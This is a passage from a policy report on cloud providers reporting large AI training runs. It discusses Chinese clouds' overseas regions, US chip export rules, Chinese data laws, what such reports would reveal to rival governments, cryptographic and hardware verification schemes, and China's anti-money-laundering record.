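| Tencent Cloud | 25 | 70 | Singapore, Hong Kong, Thailand, Japan, South Korea, Germany, the United States |

Tencent has 38 of its zones in seven mainland cities, which leaves at most 32 elsewhere, including four in Singapore and three in Hong Kong. It is growing quickly, and had 66 zones in 23 regions when it announced a region in Malaysia in August 2026 (Tencent Cloud, 2026). Alibaba opened two data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor in 2026 and now has five in the country, its largest presence in South-East Asia. Huawei has more than 7,000 European organisations as customers, according to Techzine's *Huawei Cloud gets third Availability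 Zone in Ireland*.

These counts are a poor measure of AI compute, because a zone could have thousands of AI chips or none. Alibaba Cloud's *Regions and zones* says that some products are not available everywhere. To learn which sites could train a large model, a host government would have to ask how many AI chips each one has.

### What host governments require

None of the main host governments appears to require cloud companies to routinely identify their large customers or report training runs. Their rules mostly cover security and outages.

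| Host | Main duties of a cloud company |
|---|---|
| Singapore | Follow security codes and report serious incidents, if the government designates it a major provider |
| Malaysia | Hold a telecom class licence, and get a permit before shipping American AI chips out of the country |
| EU | Manage security risks, report incidents, and answer prosecutors' orders for customer data in criminal cases |
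| Saudi Arabia | Register with the telecom regulator and follow rules on handling sensitive data |

The United Arab Emirates agreed to customer checks in a May 2025 deal with the United States, but only for a planned computing campus in Abu Dhabi. The deal reserves that campus for American and other approved cloud companies. The checks would not cover Alibaba's two data centres in Dubai, the second of which opened in October 2025.

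Malaysia may soon go further. Its trade minister said in November that the government was considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of high-performance chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The government plans to put a data-centre bill before the cabinet in 2027. Xinhua describes it as a response to concerns about energy, water and local benefits, but ministers could add chip rules.

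### Identity checks at home and abroad

Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent require much less information from customers who rent servers outside the mainland. A small customer of Alibaba's international site can usually start with an email address, a phone number and a payment method. All three companies require real-name registration when a small customer of their international sites orders servers in a mainland region, but generally not for a region abroad.

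KrASIA's *Alibaba Cloud sees itself as global backbone for China’s tech expansion* describes how Alibaba markets its overseas network to Chinese companies expanding abroad. If a Shanghai company orders Singapore servers through its mainland account, Alibaba has already checked its identity against Chinese state records. Alibaba may therefore have better proof of that company's identity than of a Singaporean start-up's.

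A host government could close this gap for local companies fairly easily. Singapore already makes most companies report who controls more than 25 per cent of them to a register open to investigators but not the public. A cloud company could report the customer's Singapore company number, and the authority could use it to look up the owners.

### Chinese developers that rent from others

Chinese developers get much of their overseas compute from outside the Chinese clouds' own regions. *美 정부, 中 기업의 해외 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단 추진* (황, 2026) cites a November 2025 Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in South-East Asia on capacity leased from foreign operators.

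American rules restricted selling advanced chips to Alibaba but not renting them to it, so the company had a legal reason to rent from others even where it had its own data centres. Enforcement of the sales restriction also had a gap of about a year, from May 2025 until the Commerce Department issued guidance in May 2026. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that it is unclear how many chips exporters shipped in that period. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using those chips.

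ChinaTalk's rough estimate of a million H100-equivalents is still the best available total for these rentals, and financial records support its general scale. Loans to data centres in the region grew from almost nothing to $49 billion in about two years, according to 中财网's *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资 数百亿贷款骤停* (2026), although many of those centres also serve other customers. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys chips, reportedly made $12 billion in deals with Nvidia. Some of those chips may have ended up in China, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

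These arrangements often involve several companies. One may own the building and another the chips, while a third trains the model. A host government that regulated only companies with "cloud" in their licence could miss the chip owner, which is often the company that signs the contract with the Chinese developer.

### What the remote access rule changes

The November 2026 rule removes the main advantage of renting. Existing providers need an American licence by 17 February 2027 to keep serving large Chinese customers. A developer can wait for its provider to get a licence, keep its use below the threshold, or move the work to Chinese-made chips. Moving the work back to China would subject it to the Chinese laws that restrict reporting.

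Lenders reacted within days. 中财网 reports that banks delayed their checks on a $6.6 billion loan to Bridge Data Centres and that one bank dropped out of a $372 million loan to Digital Halo. DayOne, ByteDance's largest data-centre supplier, paused its plan to list in the United States. Lenders increasingly want proof of an American export licence before borrowers can draw money to buy chips, according to The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026).

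Loan contracts could require customer checks before any host government does. Manoj Purush of the law firm Reed Smith, quoted on the Taiwanese site Yam News, expects that operators may have to make customers disclose who really uses the compute and report changes of ownership. The sample report also requires these two facts, and a bank could refuse to release funds without them. But the bank would keep the answers to itself and would have no reason to ask about the purpose or length of a training run.

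Operators with several linked data centres may also separate the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest, as Morrison Foerster advises them to consider. That would make Chinese training runs easier to find. The law firm also thinks some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals can be contested, so an operator that named its past Chinese customers might give BIS evidence against itself.

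The host countries have mostly chosen to cooperate. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, and its trade minister told operators to comply with US AI chip rules (AsiaOne, 2026, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*). Singapore's government said it does "not condone" companies using their ties to Singapore to get around other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Both countries have a lot to lose, as BIS has threatened to downgrade the export status of countries that tolerate evasion and to blacklist companies involved in it. Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, expects the rule to reduce demand for AI compute in both existing and new data centres (박, 2026, *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*).

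### A Shanghai developer's run in Singapore

Suppose an AI company in Shanghai uses its mainland account to rent 5,000 of the sample report's chips in Alibaba's Singapore region for 60 days. The example is invented, and Alibaba may not have that many such chips there. At 40 per cent utilisation, the run comes to:

5,000 chips × 10^15 operations a second × 0.4 × 5,184,000 seconds ≈ 1.04 × 10^25 operations

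That is just over the EU threshold. The cluster's capacity is nearly seven times the limit in the remote access rule. If the chips are American and Alibaba was already supplying Chinese customers on this scale before the rule, it could probably finish a run that began on 1 December, because the 60 days would be over before the February deadline. A second run in March would need a licence.

At least four governments could demand some or all of the record.

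| Government | Whom it could ask | Legal basis | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Alibaba's Singapore company | A police order in an investigation, or a new reporting law | No routine duty at present |
| China | Alibaba's parent company and the developer | Police and state security powers | Singapore's rules may restrict what staff there can send |
| United States | The chip exporter, Alibaba and its American subsidiary | Licence conditions, or a legal order in a particular case | Chinese restrictions on files in China |
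| EU members, through the Commission | The developer | The AI Act, if the model goes on the European market | No duty on the cloud |

Singapore is in the strongest position to require a routine report, because the chips and the company operating them are both there. The American licence gives Washington a lot of leverage over Alibaba, but none if the region uses only Chinese-made chips. However, BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could itself break American export rules.

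Under Article 36 of the DSL, whether Alibaba would need Chinese approval to give a foreign agency the record depends on where the person handing over the data and the data itself are located. Alibaba's records of the Singapore run would probably be in both China and Singapore.

| Record | Likely location | Does Article 36 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip type, number and running time | Singapore | Probably not, if staff there send it |
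| Copy of the usage data for central billing | China | Yes |
| Developer's credit code and identity file | China | Yes |
| Payment from the developer's Chinese bank | China | Yes |
| Purpose stated in a Singapore order form | Singapore | Probably not, if staff there send it |

Alibaba describes zones in different regions as completely isolated from one another, but the isolation it describes is meant to contain technical failures. An account that works in both Hangzhou and Singapore needs a shared system for identity and billing, so some records probably cross the border.

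Alibaba's Singapore staff could give an authority everything needed to calculate the size of the run, but they might need Chinese approval to name the customer from the mainland file. If headquarters sent them that file after BIS had asked for it, Chinese officials could treat the transfer to Singapore and the handover to BIS as a single disclosure to BIS. Alibaba would be safer collecting the developer's name and purpose in Singapore when the developer signs up for the region, and keeping them there. The Shanghai company could provide its own registration details, and sending a few owners' names abroad would normally fall below the volume thresholds in China's export rules.

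Keeping data on a server outside China is not a complete defence, though. Article 2 of the DSL lets Beijing pursue people abroad whose handling of data harms China's national security or public interest, and Decree 835 could also apply to a foreign demand that Beijing considered improper. Beijing could easily act against Alibaba's managers in Hangzhou even if the company's Singapore business had followed Article 36 exactly. Still, Article 36 does not bind foreign governments, so it would not stop Singapore from forwarding a report it had lawfully received.

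### The National Intelligence Law

Foreign customers have the opposite worry, that Beijing could obtain their records from a Chinese cloud. Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies ask for that help, and Article 10 allows them to work abroad as well as in China. The law does not clearly exempt foreign customers' data or Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries.

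Huawei has given the most detailed reply. In 2018 it sent American regulators an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun. The firm argued that Chinese law did not authorise the state to make Huawei plant spyware or back doors in its equipment, and that the intelligence law did not bind Huawei's overseas subsidiaries. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said in 2019 that the company would refuse such a request. Supporters of Zhong Lun's reading also point out that the intelligence law requires intelligence work to be lawful and to respect people's rights.

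The Chinese government says it does not ask companies to break other countries' laws by collecting data there. Its Global Initiative on Data Security of September 2020 proposed that governments should neither require their companies to store overseas data at home nor obtain data in another country through companies without that country's permission. The initiative is not binding, but a drafter could copy both proposals into a common standard, and Beijing would find it awkward to object to them.

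Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, answered Zhong Lun in 2019 that the statutes' wording was largely irrelevant, because a Chinese company could not count on the courts to protect it if it refused the authorities. That seems right. A subsidiary in Singapore may have no direct obligation to Chinese intelligence, but its parent's executives live in China and can give it instructions.

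There is less public evidence that Beijing has used this power over cloud customers. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that a White House memo accused Alibaba of giving the Chinese state and military access to customer data, including internet addresses and payment records. Alibaba called the claims nonsense, and the US government has not published evidence that would settle the matter. A company can also give false assurances by mistake. TikTok told Ireland's data regulator for years that it did not store European users' data in China, then found in 2025 that it had stored some there.

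Technical protections help with only part of the problem. Huawei Cloud offers security zones in which customers manage their own encryption keys and platform administrators cannot see customer data (Huawei Cloud, 2026). If they work as described, these zones protect the model and its training data. They do not hide the customer's name, payments or chip use, which Huawei needs for its own business and which make up most of the sample report.

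A common standard would therefore reveal little to Beijing about a foreign customer that a Chinese cloud company didn't already know. The important exception is personal information about the customer's owners. If the standard required Alibaba to collect the names and identity numbers of the owners of a German carmaker using its Frankfurt region, Chinese officials might be able to get those details from Alibaba's files. Where the host authority has a register of company owners, the authority should look them up itself.

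### Starting with one host country

Overseas regions are probably the easiest place to start a common standard, as long as the rules cover every provider in the host country. A scheme for Chinese clouds alone would miss the foreign operators that ByteDance and others rent from, as well as Amazon and Microsoft, whose customers could be training models just as large. Beijing would also see it as one more export control.

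Singapore looks like the best candidate for applying a common standard to Chinese clouds abroad. AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, said in December that Singapore could help shape a standard for trusted AI data centres. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, wants "trusted access" to AI infrastructure under the American rule, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* (2026). All three Chinese clouds already have regions in Singapore, and Alibaba says its new sites follow local rules. Singapore could make reporting a condition of operating large clusters.

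But "trusted" is likely to mean something narrower in Washington. A standard that treated Chinese ownership as a warning sign would give developers the same reason to hide it as the American rule does. Singapore would also struggle to keep the reports away from BIS. The two governments have agreed to stay in contact over the Megaspeed investigation, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026). Singapore can hardly promise to ignore an export violation it finds in a report, but it could promise not to forward reports in bulk, and to answer American requests only when they concern a named company under investigation.

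A Singapore scheme would cover only part of China's compute. Offshore rentals are spread across several countries, and the remote access rule will probably reduce them. The scheme would test whether Alibaba can complete the form on time and whether the authority can spot a run split between clouds, but not whether MIIT would send reports abroad.

Beijing would have more reason to be interested if American companies filed the same form. Singapore would then receive reports on large American and Chinese training runs in its data centres, and could offer both governments the same summary.

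## What a training-run report would tell a rival government

If Alibaba filed the sample report with MIIT and MIIT sent every field to Washington, an intelligence analyst there would learn more than the drafters meant to disclose, although satellite images and company announcements already cover part of the report's contents.

### Reading the sample report as an analyst

The dates give early warning of a new model. If the provider reports when the contract starts, the analyst knows about three months before the run ends that the company is training a large model. The end date would also be useful to a thief, because stealing the finished weights would save a rental bill of about $43 million, while a copy from the first week would be worth very little. The thief could use a detailed weight-security field to learn which defences to expect.

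The customer, owner and payment fields connect the run to people and money. The analyst might find that a state fund controls a supposedly independent lab, or learn which bank to threaten with sanctions.

The chip fields are the most revealing. If the chips are Huawei's, the analyst learns how many one lab could get, and may be able to work out how well they perform. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of training data. Suppose the lab later releases a model that uses 200 billion parameters for each token, and says it trained the model on 20 trillion tokens. That training would have taken about 2.4 × 10^25 operations. At top speed, the 10,000 chips could have performed 7.8 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, so they averaged about 31 per cent of their top speed.

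Outsiders would value that number. ChinaTalk calls the real quality of Huawei's chips an open question, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy and poorly documented. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether the delivery company Meituan could have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, as it says it did. A report with the chip type and dates would do much to settle the matter.

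A report that lists Nvidia's B200 chips, which American rules keep out of China, would be evidence of smuggling. Estimates of smuggling are so uncertain that one case can change them. ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after news of a plot to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. But a provider with smuggled chips would have a strong reason to lie about them, so the chip type may be the least reliable field in the report as well as the most sensitive.

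The site field could help a military planner choose targets, but the address of a large commercial data centre is rarely secret. The report would also reveal which lab will be using the building and when, which would help a spy decide whose staff to recruit and whose network to break into. The purpose field, "training a general-purpose language model", adds little.

### Estimating how efficient a lab's methods are

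An analyst can learn more by combining the report with tests of the finished model. Suppose the Shanghai model performs as well as an American one on a broad set of tests, and the American lab's report shows that its run took 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The sample run took 3.1 × 10^25, so:

1.2 × 10^26 ÷ 3.1 × 10^25 ≈ 3.9

The Shanghai lab reached the same level with about a quarter of the compute. This estimate assumes 40 per cent utilisation. Its efficiency advantage would be 5.1 times at 30 per cent and 3.1 times at 50 per cent, so the analyst could still be fairly sure that the lab was several times more efficient. Washington might conclude that a fourfold lead in compute gave American labs no advantage over this one.

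The comparison can mislead. A lab would look more efficient than it was if it had trained its model on a stronger model's answers or prepared the model for the tests. The report also leaves out earlier experiments, which may have used more compute than the final run. And the analyst cannot learn the lab's methods from the ratio.

Managers of a common standard would want to make the same comparison. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose changing the compute threshold when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than earlier models needed. If the reports are too vague for that comparison, the managers will find it harder to keep the threshold up to date.

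### What outsiders already know

Satellite images show much more about buildings than about who uses them. At Huawei's Horinger campus, Cottier and Bye found four buildings with dense cooling equipment and estimated that they could supply 286 megawatts to computers. They inferred that some of the buildings were operating because images showed water vapour above a cooling tower and coloured "ghosts" left by moving fans. But their highest estimate of the site's compute is nearly four times their lowest, and the images cannot show which customers use it.

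Mapping of data centres across China is improving. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) mapped more than 1,000 Chinese data centres with over 24 gigawatts of capacity, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States. They note that published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15.

| Field | What outsiders can often find | What the report would add |
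|---|---|---|
| Customer name and ID | The lab's registration | Proof that it is training a large model now |
| Beneficial owner | Some shareholders | Any hidden owners |
| Payment source | Little | The bank, and any outside payer |
| Chip type and number | Estimates for the country and some large sites | An exact count for one lab |
| Site | The building, its power supply and its owner | Which lab is using it |
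| Dates | Rumours, then the model's release | Months of warning |
| Purpose | The company's publicity | Little |
| Weight security | Little | Anything from a bare assurance to a guide for thieves |

One report would therefore add most to what a rival knows about a lab's chips and timing. A full set of reports would also narrow the national estimates, which is why ChinaTalk's article urges Washington to adopt customer checks to "monitor our adversary". Beijing could reasonably quote that line in a negotiation.

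### Shortages in China and strengths in the United States

The same form would expose different things in each country, and Chinese reports would mostly reveal shortages. Outsiders already know about the overall shortage. Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia (*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*). The reports would also show which labs were short of chips, which were using old ones, and how much time they lost as a result. American officials could use this information to tighten export controls where they would set Chinese labs back most.

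American reports would mostly reveal strength. If one lab used all of SpaceX's Colossus 2 for 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, its run would reach about 3.5 × 10^27 operations, more than 100 times the sample run. American companies often advertise their largest clusters, so the capacity would not surprise Beijing. But Chinese planners would learn how large a run American labs considered worth paying for, and when to expect the resulting model.

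The United States may have more to lose than China on training methods. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download them and count their parameters. If the developer also publishes the amount of training data, outsiders can estimate the compute without a report. The leading American labs keep their weights private, and OpenAI withheld the training compute for GPT-4 in 2023. An exact report would let Chinese analysts calculate efficiency for models where they now have to guess.

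### The trade-off between transparency and security

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models a similar problem, in which a state that might arm bargains with a rival that wants to stop it. A deal would save both the cost of an arms race, but the monitoring must be good enough that the state would probably be caught arming in secret. It must also reveal so little else that the rival gains more by keeping the deal than by exploiting what it learns. Sometimes no level of monitoring does both, and then no deal is possible.

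In Coe and Vaynman's model, a strong temptation to cheat does not by itself rule out a deal. If monitoring exposed nothing except arming, the two sides could always make it strict enough to deter cheating. They show in an appendix that the main results also hold when both sides can arm.

In their cases, the trade-off was severe when inspections would also have exposed a state's vulnerabilities. Iraq blocked inspectors from Saddam Hussein's palaces in the 1990s even though it had stopped its weapons programmes by 1996. The palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam also lived in them, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces partly because they would have exposed "the bareness of the cupboard". The great powers did manage to limit battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to see.

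A large data centre, like a battleship, is hard to hide, so governments can monitor each other's total computing capacity fairly well without cooperating. But an operator can switch chips from answering users' questions to training a model by changing the software, much as the aircraft factories that the interwar powers failed to limit could switch from civilian aircraft to bombers. Satellites can't detect this switch, so governments need some cooperation to monitor training.

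The risk of exploitation also applies here. Coe and Vaynman count sanctions among the ways a rival can respond, and American chip controls are one such response. Beijing has reason to fear that Washington would use the reports' chip fields to tighten those controls. Under Coe and Vaynman's model, a promise not to do so, such as the clause barring export-control officials from the reports, would be hard to believe.

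The theory also fits less well because a common standard would require notice of large training runs without limiting them. A lab that hid a run would gain secrecy but no extra right to train, so the temptation to cheat should be weaker than under an arms treaty, and looser monitoring might be enough. But the deal would also bring smaller benefits. In Coe and Vaynman's theory, states accept exposure because they avoid an arms race, while governments that exchanged reports would still be racing, so even modest exposure could stop them from agreeing.

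The trade-off seems mild for a customer's registered name but severe for the type and number of chips, so negotiators should consider each field of the report separately.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how negotiators can ease the trade-off. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept them at its own sites. The final treaty allowed more limited inspections, and the United States devised a sensor that could detect banned missiles leaving one Soviet factory without revealing the design of other missiles.

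### Bands, delays and totals

Reporting compute in **broad bands** would have a similar effect. If a report gave only the range suggested earlier, 10^25 to 10^26 operations, and had no chip fields, the ratio in the efficiency comparison could be anywhere from 1.2 to 12, too wide to be much use. Washington would also learn nothing about Huawei's chips or smuggled ones.

If reports gave compute only in bands, a rival government could not tell how much of China's capacity the reported runs used. A hundred runs in this band could use anywhere from about 4 to 36 per cent of what China's official AI compute could perform in a year at 40 per cent utilisation. Reporting in bands needs no new technology, but nobody appears to have tested it on real compute reports.

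**Delay** hides when a run takes place. If MIIT reported a run six months after it ended, the lab might already have released the model, and a thief could not use the report to time an attack. But the report would come too late to warn anyone of a dangerous run, and the evidence behind it might be disappearing, because Chinese law requires network operators to keep logs for only six months. Delay also does little to hide the lab's efficiency, because the analyst can make the comparison later.

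**Reports on totals alone** would hide individual customers if each total covered enough of them. Suppose MIIT announced that Chinese labs had carried out three large runs in a quarter, using 1.2 × 10^26 operations in all. If two of the labs had published figures of 4 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 for their runs, anyone could subtract those to find that the third took 3 × 10^25. To prevent this, MIIT would have to combine more runs or wait longer before publishing. Washington could not check a particular run or notice a missing one, and the ninefold jump in China's official capacity figures shows that a total proves little without the underlying records.

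**A neutral recipient** could see the full reports and tell each government only whether the other was complying. This hides more from a rival than any other method, but the rival has to accept the recipient's judgement and trust its staff. The United States reportedly infiltrated the UN inspection teams in Iraq, which Coe and Vaynman cite as a warning about third-party monitors. The IAEA has long handled confidential nuclear information, but no comparable body exists for compute.

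### Commitments opened on challenge

A government can publish a cryptographic hash of a secret report and later prove that the report has not changed. A hash is a short code computed from a file of any size. Changing the file changes the code, and nobody can practically work out the file from the code.

*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) describes such a system for North Korea's nuclear sites. North Korea would divide its map into 151,200 points and create an entry for each, including the empty ones. It would hash every entry, then repeatedly hash the results in pairs until one code remained. It would give the United States that code at the start of talks and reveal individual entries later. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes similar cryptographic "passports" for individual warheads.

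MIIT could do this for data centres. Each month it would create one entry for each of, say, 1,000 sites, containing either the full training-run reports or a statement that there were none. It would add a random number to each entry so that an outsider couldn't guess the contents and check the guess against the hash. MIIT would then publish one code for the whole month.

If Washington became suspicious of a site in Ningxia, it could ask MIIT to open the site's entry. MIIT would supply the entry and ten hashes, enough to show that the entry belonged to the published set without revealing anything about the other 999 sites. MIIT could also build the entry in layers, so that it could first reveal that a large run had taken place and only later the number of chips.

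Washington could also ask for reports at random. If providers filed 1,200 reports a year and one in 20 was false, opening 60 would give a roughly 95 per cent chance of including at least one false report. Inspectors would still have to recognise it, because a hash proves only that MIIT has not altered the report, not that Alibaba told MIIT the truth. Hash functions are in everyday use, but the North Korean scheme has only been worked out on paper, and nobody appears to have tried a similar scheme for compute.

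### Checking the truth without opening the data centre

Researchers are trying to close that gap. One aim, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), is to show that chips are not part of a large training run while revealing as little as possible about what they are doing.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that hashes all data entering and leaving a data centre. The inspecting side receives only the hashes, which the operator can verify by watching the line. An inspector can later pick a hash and require the operator to send the original data to a sealed facility, which checks whether it matches the declared work. If one record in 1,000 were misreported, opening 3,200 random records would detect the misreporting with 96 per cent confidence.

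The device would not stop a lab from training a secret model, but it should make the model hard to move out unnoticed, provided the site is guarded against hidden connections. The device is still only a design, although Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

Zero-knowledge proofs go further, letting a lab prove, without revealing its data or model, that it carried out a stated computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of a limited form of fine-tuning, on models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving the 90-day sample run on the same hardware would take nearly 250 years. Proving something about the report itself, such as that its exact figure falls within the declared band, would take far less computation.

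*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 hardware-related mechanisms and found that those most needed for checking compliance with a treaty were the least mature. Of the other methods, authorities could use cloud billing records now. Software that recognises AI training from power use and network traffic has reached 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to fool it. Meters built into the chips would take leading companies 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to spread widely enough.

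*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three use technology in or around the chips, and Baker and colleagues expect cheats to be able to get around it until researchers make substantial progress. The other three are whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence, which governments could use much sooner. It is unclear how well these three would work, and whistleblowers in particular would need protection from their own governments.

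In a first version, MIIT could send Washington the customer's name, the compute band and the quarter of the run. It would publish a monthly hash of the full reports and open a few dozen a year to a neutral secretariat, whose inspectors would compare them with the provider's bills and the site's power records. Washington would have to give up the chip fields, the most useful ones for enforcing its export controls, and Beijing would have to let outsiders read some complete reports, including ones it had not chosen.

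## What China's record in finance and auditing suggests

China already lets outsiders examine some of its customer checks and company records. Evaluators from FATF, the anti-money-laundering body, have graded how well Chinese banks identify their customers, and American inspectors read the files of Chinese accounting firms. China joined FATF willingly but kept the American inspectors out for about two decades. Neither arrangement covers AI, but a common compute customer standard would make similar demands.

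### How FATF separates laws from results

FATF gives each country two sets of grades. The first, for technical compliance, measures how well the country's laws and institutions match FATF's 40 recommendations, on a scale of "compliant", "largely compliant", "partially compliant" and "non-compliant". The second, for effectiveness, measures how far the country achieves 11 results in practice, such as banks knowing who their customers are. Evaluators can grade laws mostly from documents, but they grade results by visiting the country, questioning officials and companies, and studying cases and statistics.

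International Monetary Fund staff led China's most recent full evaluation, FATF's *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing measures* (2019). The evaluators spent 19 days in the country in July 2018. China did much better on its laws than on its results. It was compliant or largely compliant with 22 of FATF's 40 recommendations, but FATF rated only three of the 11 results "substantial", with four "moderate", four "low" and none "high".

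The table shows the grades that matter most for a compute standard. The 2022 column includes later upgrades, which cover only the law.

| Subject | Law in 2019 | Law in 2022 | Practice in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | Largely compliant | Largely compliant | Low |
| Company ownership | Non-compliant | Partially compliant | Low |
| Supervision of financial firms | Partially compliant | Largely compliant | Moderate |
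| Financial intelligence unit | Partially compliant | Largely compliant | Moderate |
| Cooperation between agencies across borders | Largely compliant | Largely compliant | Moderate |

The gap is widest for customer checks. FATF's executive summary describes notable weaknesses in how financial firms identified customers, verified them, traced their beneficial owners and checked them again later. The law required these checks, and a regulator was responsible for enforcing them. Chinese clouds are strong on paper at establishing a customer's name, but the financial firms' record is a reason to test whether the clouds do it well in practice.

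Small fines probably contributed. The central bank's money-laundering fines averaged about 41 million yuan a year, while the country's banks held about 252 trillion yuan in assets. That is about 16 yuan in fines a year for every 100 million yuan of assets. FATF judged the penalties too small to deter anyone.

China's law and practice on company ownership were both poor. Anyone could look up a company's basic details online, but they were not always accurate, and people could get around the registration rules by using a stand-in. Officials had no reliable way to find the real owner quickly.

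Outside finance, FATF found that estate agents, lawyers and dealers in precious metals generally did not verify customers as the standard requires and reported almost no suspicious transactions. Cloud companies resemble these businesses in that no regulator has made them trace their customers' owners before. But China has only a few large cloud companies, all of them licensed, so MIIT could supervise them much more easily than the central bank can supervise thousands of estate agents.

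### Reforms since 2019

China worked to raise its ratings, as it had after an earlier evaluation. After that earlier evaluation, FATF put China on a lighter reporting schedule in October 2008 and later released it from regular follow-up, according to FATF's *Follow-up Report to the Mutual Evaluation Report of China*.

China received three rating upgrades in FATF's *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing measures* (2020), six in the 2021 follow-up and two in the 2022 follow-up. Experts from other countries, including officials from Greece, Britain, Russia and Portugal, reviewed its claims. FATF's *China's progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering and terrorist financing* (2022) lists China as compliant or largely compliant on 31 recommendations, up from 22.

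The grade for company ownership rose because most companies now had to report their beneficial owners or face penalties. China still had no measures for nominee shareholders, who hold shares on someone else's behalf. The rules for estate agents, lawyers and similar businesses stayed non-compliant.

FATF did not reassess effectiveness in any of its three follow-ups, so the "low" grade for customer checks describes banks as they were in 2018.

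The revised Anti-Money Laundering Law, in force since January 2025, closed more of the legal gaps. It covers estate agents, law firms, accountants and dealers in precious metals when they handle certain transactions, and it gives the beneficial-owner register a firmer legal basis. It requires financial firms to find out why a customer wants their services and, for riskier customers, where the money comes from and what it is for. Chinese cloud providers do not have to ask any of this, so a standard with payment and purpose fields would give them a duty that Chinese banks already have.

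The law is stricter about foreign governments. Under Article 50, if a foreign state directly demands customer or transaction data without reciprocity or an agreement with China, a financial firm may not hand over the data on its own authority. The firm may give a foreign regulator a summary of its compliance after reporting the request to the Chinese authorities. The provision is a useful precedent for a training-run report that gives compute only as a broad range.

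FATF has not yet published a grade for how well the new law works. It began publishing reports from its current evaluation round in December 2025, but as of August 2026 the newest report on its country page for China was from November 2022. China's next evaluation will be better evidence than anything now available, because it should show whether banks that have long been required to trace owners now do so. If the grade for practice is still low, a drafter should not expect cloud companies to do better in their first years.

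### How China exchanges financial intelligence

A financial intelligence unit is the office that receives banks' reports of suspicious transactions and passes the useful ones to investigators. MIIT would have a similar role under the compute standard. China's unit is part of the central bank and has three components: an analysis centre called CAMLMAC, the bank's anti-money-laundering bureau, and 36 provincial branches. In 2018 no component had access to all the data, and a branch needed its president's signature to send information to investigators. By 2021 a new shared database had largely solved the access problem. Training-run reports could be similarly divided between offices if they were collected locally, which is another reason to send them straight to the ministry.

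China does not appear to belong to the Egmont Group, the network through which national financial intelligence units exchange information. FATF criticised China in 2019, 2020 and 2021 for not making an "unconditional application" to join. FATF does not name the condition, but the likely obstacle is Taiwan, whose unit is a member. By 2021 FATF considered the missing application a minor fault and upgraded its rating of China's unit anyway.

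China exchanges information through bilateral agreements instead. CAMLMAC signed one with its American counterpart, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, in December 2015 (FinCEN, 2015) and another with Fiji in 2021 (Fiji FIU, *FIU signs MOU with CAMLMAC*, 2021). These agreements let Beijing cooperate with other governments without joining a body that includes Taiwan.

China is slow to process requests for legal assistance in criminal cases. FATF blamed a complicated procedure for checking each request against Chinese law, although officials could speed up urgent ones. Foreign governments gave mixed reports of China's cooperation. CAMLMAC sent far fewer requests abroad than it received. FATF advised China to send more requests and to answer foreign ones faster.

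This record is a reason to prefer automatic transfers to requests. If MIIT forwarded a fixed set of fields every month, nobody would have to check each report against Chinese law. Follow-up questions would still be requests, including any demand that MIIT disclose a full report whose hash it had published. A standard should set a deadline for answering them, ideally a few weeks, so that the answers arrive before the provider is allowed to delete its logs after six months.

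### Two decades without audit inspections

Companies that sell shares in the United States must have their accounts audited, and an American regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspects the auditors. Congress created the PCAOB in 2002 after accounting fraud at the energy company Enron. PCAOB inspectors read audit working papers, the files in which accountants record what they checked and found.

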